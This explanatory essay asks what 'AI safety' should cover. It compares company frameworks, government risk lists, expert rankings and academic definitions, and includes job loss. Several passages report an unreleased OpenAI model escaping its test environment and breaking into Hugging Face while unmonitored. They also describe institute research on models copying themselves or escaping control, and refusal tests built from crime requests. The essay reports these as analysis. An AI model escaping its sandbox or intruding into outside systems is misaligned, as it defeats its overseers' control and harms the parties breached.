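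A long list could also weaken the commitments that matter most. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic fears that if lawmakers tie rules against catastrophe to pointless ones, people will resent both. If a company had to halt a release whenever its model crossed any of 50 thresholds, from helping start a pandemic to producing stereotyped pictures, it would either release almost nothing or get used to making exceptions, and the second seems much more likely.

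In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires OpenAI to stop further development at this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

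Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable models, although this adds roughly 20% to the computing required. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A general promise to prevent harm would not obviously have led to such a specific and expensive response.

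Short frameworks are also easier to turn into law, so regulators can end up enforcing commitments that began as voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

Until that happens, the company that made a promise can also change it. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious reason, but thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling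 Policy v3* that the company broke promises on which people had based important decisions. In the same month that Astra approached the top threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework.

Some of the thresholds are also hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. ailabwatch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A threshold also doesn't protect people if the company misjudges the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing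 AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Measurability is a good reason for making commitments specific, but not for limiting them to catastrophes. A limit on how many abusive passages a labeller reads in a shift would be far easier to check than whether a model could escape human control. The same is true of a cap on nitrogen oxides per megawatt or a maximum miss rate for messages about suicide in Hausa.

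The worry about diluting the frameworks is a better reason to leave such limits out, but a company could address it by putting the limits in a separate document with its own thresholds and person in charge. Anthropic already uses separate documents in a similar way for legal duties that go beyond its scaling policy, so that the policy can stay focused on catastrophic risk.

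## Which harms official definitions and risk lists include

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their strictest safety rules for catastrophes, and covered bias, labelling work and pollution in other documents or not at all. Public bodies' choices about which harms to cover can matter more, because a regulator can turn a list of risks into a legal duty. Britain narrowed its list in 2025.

### Why Britain's institute changed its name

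Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study advanced AI for the government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

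Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that it matched what the public expects of such an organisation, though he cited no evidence. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a fund for research on fairness and work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

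Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". His department went further, telling UKTN that bias and free speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*).

That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, but they could both be accurate if bias was part of the institute's remit and got little of its attention. In that case, the renaming ended a commitment to work on bias more than it ended actual research. Some of the work did change, since Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

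Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out bias. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade". He argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

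Birtwistle's question is harder for Kyle to answer. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. A research fund can support better methods for detecting bias, but it doesn't give anyone that access. But people hired to test whether a model can help make a weapon may not be the right people to judge whether a recruitment tool is fair. Moving the work on bias to another body would be reasonable if that body could also test the models.

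### What the institute studies now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence. The institute chooses areas where AI could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, where the most advanced models make the danger worse, and where a government research body is well placed to help.

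The AI Security Institute's six areas cover much more than harmful content. The work on autonomous systems, for example, includes studying whether a model could copy itself across the internet or escape human control. In a job advert, the institute also listed harm to psychological wellbeing among the subjects its Societal Impacts team studies, so the crises described in the suits over ChatGPT are within its scope. Biased screening of job applicants is no longer in scope, and the harms to the labellers in Nairobi and the neighbours of xAI's turbines don't fit any of the six areas. Sunak's earlier description didn't mention labour or pollution either.

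The institute also tests refusals directly. Its researchers wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing, and reworded them to make a large collection. They gave these to several models and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. They report the gaps they find to developers, who can use them in refusal training.

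The institute acknowledges that these tests covered only single text requests. They left out long conversations, where OpenAI says safeguards become less reliable. Tests of this kind also can't show whether criminals would have found the same help elsewhere, so the institute plans separate studies comparing people who use AI with people who use only an internet search.

### The American list and its revision

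The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes bias in its list of AI risks. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1), which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote under an executive order from President Biden.

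An unofficial guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. Two concern harmful content: one covers dangerous, violent or hateful material, and the other covers obscene or degrading material. Others include harmful bias, environmental impacts, privacy, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confabulation, NIST's term for false statements that a model presents confidently. Job loss and the treatment of data workers are not among the 12.

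NIST may shorten the list. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. By June 2026 NIST said on its website that it was revising the framework, but it had not published a new version, and the 2024 profile was still in place. If NIST also applies the instruction to the profile, the entries on environmental impacts, bias and the integrity of information are the most likely to be cut.

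The American plan would have removed some of the same subjects that the British government did, but for a different reason. In Britain, Kyle said that other officials would handle bias. The American administration objected to the subjects themselves because it wanted to keep what it regarded as ideology out of AI.

### Lists for testers and lists for planners

The list closest to a narrow definition of safety comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that publishes standard tests for AI. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark, from December 2024, scores chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and defamation. Testers send the chatbot prompts and grade its answers, so every category has to be a problem that can appear in an answer. The benchmark doesn't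 cover exhaust fumes or wages because prompts can't reveal them.

IBM wrote its list to help businesses identify what might go wrong before they adopt an AI system. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) defines more than 60 risks, from hallucination to plagiarism. One of them, "human exploitation", matches the labellers' complaint almost exactly. It covers workers who train AI models without adequate working conditions, fair pay or health care, including mental health care. The atlas has separate entries for job loss, the environment, biased decisions and toxic output.

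Bagehorn and colleagues' risk atlas groups risks by where they arise. It lists toxic output and biased decisions under "output", and exploitation, job loss and environmental damage under "non-technical". Their software links some risks to detectors, which are filters that can run alongside a model, and others to recommended actions for the organisation to carry out. A company can therefore keep a harm on its list even if no filter could catch it. But the atlas is a vocabulary, and a company may decide that an entry doesn't apply to its own use and simply document that decision. An employer that buys a finished chatbot could easily do this with human exploitation, since someone else hired the people who labelled the training data.

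The widest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts most of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Toxic content is one subdomain. Six others make up a domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes inequality and unemployment, the concentration of power, and data centres' energy use. The subdomain on inequality also covers declining job quality and "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", a phrase that could include data workers, though the definition doesn't mention them.

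### Definitions that start from the damage

Europe's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, instead define an incident by its results.

Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
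- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of European legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD's definition, also from 2024, is similar, but it covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system and includes breaches of labour rights. The case of the labellers in Nairobi who read accounts of child abuse would be hard to fit into the European definition, because no AI system malfunctioned. It fits the OECD's much better, because the work was part of developing a system and the workers allege damage to their health. Ordinary exhaust from the turbines in Southaven also fits the OECD's definition better, since it involves no malfunction but comes from developing and using AI.

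Neither definition requires the harm to come from something a model wrote. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide after months of conversation, the death could count under both, even if no single message broke a content rule. A hateful reply with no serious consequences wouldn't count as a serious incident in Europe, although any content filter should block it.

Definitions of this kind suit sudden events better than slow damage. In an early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. This is weak evidence that AI rarely harms the environment, because a data centre can add to pollution every day without causing the kind of dated event, such as a breakdown or a scandal, that reporters usually cover.

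Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is closer to the companies' frameworks. It helps developers of the most powerful models show that they meet the AI Act's requirements on systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market. The code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same four. Signatories must also consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights, public health or society as a whole. Discrimination or environmental damage could therefore count, but the developer is the first to judge whether either is serious enough.

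The table compares the seven texts. "Partly" means that a text covers the harm only through a broader heading or under some condition.

| Text | Harmful content | Bias | Data workers | Job loss | Environment | Fundamental rights | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
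| EU code of practice | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OECD, AI incident | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AILuminate | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. AILuminate gets "partly" for bias because it tests for hate but not for unfair decisions, and IBM gets "partly" for catastrophic misuse because its entry on dangerous use doesn't specify a scale of harm. Even so, all seven texts cover harmful content at least in part, and only the IBM and MIT lists clearly include job loss. The most complete lists also impose the fewest obligations. IBM can easily add an entry on exploitation to a catalogue, whereas a regulator that adds one has to decide what companies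 must do about it and how to check compliance.

### Which texts create legal duties

Only the European texts are tied directly to legal duties. Under the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants. If such software broke European equality law, its provider would have to report it, a protection for rejected applicants that Derek Mobley lacked when he sued Workday. But in May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until 2027, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

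Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but developers that decline, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet these duties under the Act.

NIST, the OECD, MLCommons, IBM and MIT can't require a company to do anything, but legislators can use their work in laws. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence against some claims if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. If NIST drops bias or the environment from the profile, that could change what a company in Texas has to do to qualify for the defence.

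Employment and pollution laws already applied in Nairobi and Southaven, so including the harms to people there on an official AI list would mainly add an earlier duty to look for those harms or report them.

### How many of MIT's 24 risks could a filter reduce?

The MIT list is broad enough to give a rough measure of how many kinds of AI harm filtering could reduce. In ten of its 24 subdomains, a content filter or a refusal could plausibly prevent some of the harm by blocking a request or an answer, five of them directly and five in part. This count uses the subdomain definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

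In the first five, someone either asks the model for something harmful or receives it:

- toxic content
- loss of privacy, when a model reveals personal data
- disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale
- cyberattacks and weapons
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

MIT puts humiliating sexual images under the last of these, so Grok's pictures of undressed women belong there and not under toxic content.

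For the other five, blocking would deal with only some of the ways the harm occurs. A filter can stop a demeaning picture, but not a biased ranking of job applicants. It can block some hidden instructions that attackers plant to hijack a model, but not a flaw in the hardware. It can catch some false statements by checking them against source documents. A refusal can send a user in a medical emergency to a doctor, but it does little about months of emotional dependence. Filters can keep a model's dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but those capabilities could also cause harm through an accident or a model that pursues its own goals.

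That leaves 14 risks. Six are socioeconomic and environmental: concentrated power, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, the race between developers, weak regulation, and environmental damage. None of these depends on whether a particular answer gets through. Another is unequal performance across groups, which a filter can make worse, as the tests on African American English showed. Two more, the loss of a shared sense of reality and the loss of human agency, build up across millions of acceptable answers. The last five are misaligned goals, unreliable performance, opaque decisions, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from many AI agents interacting.

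Several of these could reasonably be classified differently. Developers now run classifiers on what AI agents do as well as on what chatbots write, and if the classifiers for agents count as content filters, misaligned goals and multi-agent risks could be added, for a total of 12. A stricter count, limited to the first group, would give five.

The total does not measure how much harm filters prevent. MIT's compilers could have split weapons into four subdomains or merged the six socioeconomic ones into two, which would have changed the fraction without changing the harms themselves. A filter that stopped one pandemic would also matter more than most of the other entries put together. The count does show that the limits of filtering go well beyond labour and pollution, since several of the 14 are technical problems that AI developers themselves call safety problems.

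### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Experts have also estimated how much harm each of MIT's subdomains might cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then may revise their answers. The study drew 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

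The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and then assuming they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

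The researchers turned the points into a severity score from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the experts put 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

If governments and companies carried on as before, these five risks scored highest:

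- dangerous capabilities, 3.49
- competition between developers, 3.49
- weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49
- concentration of power, 3.47
- false information, 3.44

With practical mitigation, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Of these, three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power). The experts put toxic content lower, at between 5% and 10%.

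This supports the critics, but less than it first appears to, because the first scenario assumed that companies kept up their existing practices, which presumably include filters and refusal training. Toxic content may rank lower partly because those protections work. One expert predicted that stronger default filters would reduce the reach of toxic content, and thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own within five years.

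Filters also work against weapons and cyberattacks and, in part, against dangerous capabilities. These two risks had the highest chances of catastrophe in the first scenario, at 21.0% and 21.5% respectively, and both fell by about half under practical mitigation. Environmental harm fell only from 17% to 12%, according to PPC Land. The experts may have seen fewer good remedies for it, or its lower starting figure may have left less room to fall. Saeri and colleagues could not tell which.

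The experts also rated users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for acting on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people most exposed to a dangerous technology often aren't the ones responsible for making it safe. Airline passengers, for example, don't inspect the engines. But according to the researchers, aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that make the responsible people act, and AI mostly doesn't yet.

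### How much weight the ranking can bear

The scores are too close together to rank the risks reliably. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities has a margin of about five percentage points either way. Some risks also had small panels, with only 34 experts claiming knowledge of environmental harm and 58 of toxic content. People who choose to specialise in a risk may take it more seriously than others would, so ranking environmental harm against toxic content partly means comparing two groups of specialists.

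The scale probably rates economic harm too highly relative to deaths. If a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally catastrophic, each life is worth $100,000, whereas American government agencies typically use a figure above $10 million. MIT FutureTech told the experts to choose the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe. One panellist, quoted by PPC Land, imagined 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year who each lose a year's work to AI. Their combined loss of $10 million would be "substantial" harm on this scale, and the same loss for each of two million people would be "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm.

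Other harms fit the scale badly. Its ten types of harm include physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but not working conditions. The researchers define affected stakeholders as those "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs", but no AI decision or output harmed the labellers in Nairobi or the families in Southaven. Only two of the experts who gave a region came from Africa, so the panel had little direct knowledge of the places where many data workers live.

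Overreliance on AI, the category closest to the lawsuits over ChatGPT, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. One explanation the researchers offer is that people worry more about prominent risks outside their own field. Another is that the severity scale misses something. This seems likely for a harm that reaches people one at a time and rarely kills thousands in a single event.

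The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Vasco Grilo commented on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by Slattery, one of the researchers, and asked how much the figures would change if the experts had considered every source of each danger instead of AI alone. If they hardly changed, people might be blaming AI for risks that already existed. The study does not make this comparison. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into one overall probability, because the categories overlap.

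The study's most important gap, for someone deciding what to include under safety, is that it does not cover which remedies work or what they cost. A regulator might do more good by requiring a cheap filter against a moderate risk than by spending the same money on a more serious one that nobody knows how to reduce. A limit on turbine exhaust might be cheaper than either. The researchers next plan to examine the public documents of AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concerns.

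## Proposals to define AI safety as preventing all harm from AI

Official risk lists differ partly because they serve different purposes, but some researchers think the field of AI safety should have one broad definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems.

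Defining AI safety as preventing all harm from AI sets the scope of a research field, but it doesn't establish what makes a product safe. A study of how to protect data workers would count as AI safety research, but it wouldn't follow that a chatbot is unsafe because a contractor underpaid the people who labelled its data. The charge that companies mislead the public is about products, so the definition alone doesn't support it.

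### What researchers say and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many researchers would accept their definition if asked, but argue that the same researchers apply a narrower one in practice. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they use, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. For example, a doorman who says that all adults are welcome but turns away anyone in trainers has a manifest rule about age and an operative rule that includes shoes.

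Supporters of these proposals mostly rely on quotations as evidence. Wikipedia's article on AI safety described the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The stated aim of an influential 2021 paper was to make machine learning more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Research on bias or privacy fits the broad definitions, but safety researchers often treat it as outside their field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

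*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers, of which only 28, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. 37% described no harm, and none named Black communities. The share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. The abstracts tended to describe what a model did, such as giving way to an attack, rather than whom it affected. Someone who studies such attacks may worry about catastrophe without saying so in an abstract, so the 1.3% figure probably understates researchers' concern about it. Even so, much of the field seems to use a concept of safety closer to the narrow definition than to a fear of extinction.

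Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about this boundary because it influences what researchers read, which projects get money and which experts politicians consult.

### Two tests for a definition

They then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They say a good one should explain what unites the research that everyone already calls AI safety and should help reduce harm from AI. They compare the Safety Conception with two rivals. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them.

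A focus on catastrophe does badly on the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training text. The engineering view leaves out different work, including philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license large models. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that anything would unite the projects it covered.

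For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they should prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The first should prevent the most harm, because the other two will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a focus on catastrophe encourages gatekeeping. If two teams ran much the same experiment on a current model, only the team that linked its results to future disasters would count as doing "safety" research, and the people most likely to make that link already share the worry about such disasters. A company could also use the restricted definition to talk about safety while it resists regulation.

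The first community comes out ahead in this comparison largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that it can rank projects by the harm they would prevent. A broad definition doesn't supply that ranking, and in the survey of 272 experts, the severity scores were too close together to put the top risks in order. A community with a broad remit might fund whatever was fashionable, while a group of specialists who knew one danger well might achieve more. Still, the argument gives a good reason not to reject a project just because it concerns a present or moderate harm.

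The Safety Conception leaves out research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could improve life. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that safety research assumes that the outcomes it studies are harmful and measurable. Work that challenges those assumptions often belongs to another field, which matters in the case of job loss.

### Critics who distrust the word "safe"

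In a 2023 article in *Science*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked on whose terms AI was supposed to be safe. In the opening, reprinted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that big AI companies said they were investing in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks within the larger social systems around it. For example, a technical test might show that a hiring tool matches skills accurately, but a sociotechnical study would also check whether recruiters ever open the applications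 that the tool marks "low".

The car industry offers a precedent. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), manufacturers once promoted an idea of safety that covered driver education, law enforcement and road design, none of which they controlled. The campaigner Ralph Nader later redefined safety to include the vehicle as people actually used it. The parallel with AI is partial, because car makers had directed attention away from their product, whereas a company that filters its chatbot accepts responsibility for at least part of what the chatbot does.

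Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the label could make harmful systems respectable. The main example is a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her gender or race. The software has passed its quality checks and no hacker has interfered with it, but it has harmed her. She would normally have to prove the harm, and the evidence may be inside a system that doesn't explain its decisions. Deepak P. therefore stresses transparency about a system's code, training data and goals, and about the grounds for each decision. The missing age data in the Workday case supports this point.

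Deepak P. is less convincing in arguing that Europe's AI Act shifted from the safety of people to the safety of AI as enthusiasm for "AI safety" grew. The argument relies on comparing the 2021 draft with a single sentence in a 2023 press release, and that sentence also contains a promise to respect fundamental rights. Harm to people is also central to how the adopted Act defines a serious incident.

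Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to the language of risk itself, arguing that it favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedy. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, news reports described rogue, out-of-control AI. The human decisions that contributed to the breach got less attention. An independent investigation detailed several of them but treated governance as outside its scope.

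A broader definition of safety would not answer this objection, because prevention addresses only future harm. Someone whom AI has already harmed may want compensation or a decision reversed, which *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* classes as redress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that such justice is a separate goal. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) was similarly wary when US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Her definition was broad but still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

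Governments have begun to use human rights as an alternative starting point. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on 6 October 2026, without a vote.

### The case for treating job loss as a safety problem

Job loss is the hardest case for the broad definition, because AI can put someone out of work without any malfunction, misuse or offensive output. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the field should address it. They criticize safety researchers for concentrating on filtering harmful content, preventing manipulation and averting catastrophes while neglecting AI's effect on people's livelihoods.

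Part of their argument comes from the economics of saving. People usually try to keep their standard of living steady by borrowing when their income is low, saving when they earn well and spending the savings in retirement. This works only if they can roughly predict what they will earn. If AI makes careers unpredictable, even workers who never lose a job may spend less and save more as a precaution. Much of the gain from AI goes to people who own AI companies or already have scarce skills.

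Hazra and colleagues also worry that students will learn less if AI does their work, that poorer countries will depend on technology they don't control, and that companies train models on the work of writers and artists who then have to compete with those models. They cite a study of online freelancing that found weekly job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's launch, compared with posts for manual-intensive work.

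Their recommendations cover a lot of ground:

- Governments should expand unemployment insurance and retraining.
- Developers should make their data and models open, which would weaken the largest companies' hold on the industry.
- Universities and conferences should keep up with tools that detect AI-written text.
- The law should require AI companies to watermark what their models generate.
- Companies should disclose their training data and pay royalties to the people who created it.
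- Workers should have a say in AI policy, so that the largest firms don't write their own rules.

For the royalties, they point to a scheme based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It pays each contributor the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a model earns nothing without books by either of two novelists, Ann and Ben. It earns $6 with only Ann's books, $2 with only Ben's and $10 with both. Ann adds $6 if she joins first and $8 if she joins second, so she gets $7. Ben adds $2 if he joins first and $4 if he joins second, so he gets $3. With millions of authors, nobody could work through every order, so a real scheme would have to approximate the averages.

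A company's safety team could carry out very little of this list. The call for openness also conflicts with content filtering, because someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filter. Open models might spread the benefits of AI more widely but also make AI easier to misuse. Both effects are matters of safety under the broad definition, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

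### What has happened to employment so far

Evidence from 2026 points to trouble for young people looking for work, not a general loss of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

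The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces human tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The patterns weaken when the researchers account for education and are stronger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and some began before generative AI.

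Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland similarly found, in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs any faster.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested the common prediction that graduates would have a terrible summer in 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment, compared either with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, but it still didn't rise significantly that summer. This result can fit with the other two because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison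 covers graduates as a whole, and a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger but less informative estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Job growth might also have slowed for other reasons.

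A person who misses out on a first job because of AI will rarely know it. Like biased screening, this harm can be seen only when someone compares large groups.

### Unsafe or unjust?

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes". Suppose an accounting firm replaces ten bookkeepers with software that does the work accurately. Its customers pay less, but the bookkeepers lose their income. The definition would exclude that loss, because the firm bought the software to stop paying the bookkeepers.

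Intention is a poor test of safety, though. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that AI developers have avoided responsibility by "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". A surveillance system that helps a government find and jail its critics does what its owner wants, but it would be strange to call it safe for that reason.

The kind of harm is a better guide. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, which commonly calls a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Turbine exhaust, the labellers' trauma and a chatbot's contribution to a suicide all involve the kind of harm this definition covers, but lost wages and a discriminatory ranking don't. The definition has the advantage that nobody designed it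 to suit AI companies. It covers two harms that the companies' safety frameworks leave out, and it excludes job loss whether AI, tractors or spreadsheets cause it.

Losing a job can damage someone's health whether the work goes to software or to a cheaper factory abroad, and few people would call the factory's products unsafe for that reason. The bookkeepers' case seems wrong because they lose their jobs while the firm, its customers and the software's developer share the gain. That is a complaint about justice, and most of the remedies would share the gain more fairly without making the software safer. Hazra and colleagues suggest unemployment insurance and royalties. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, who would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

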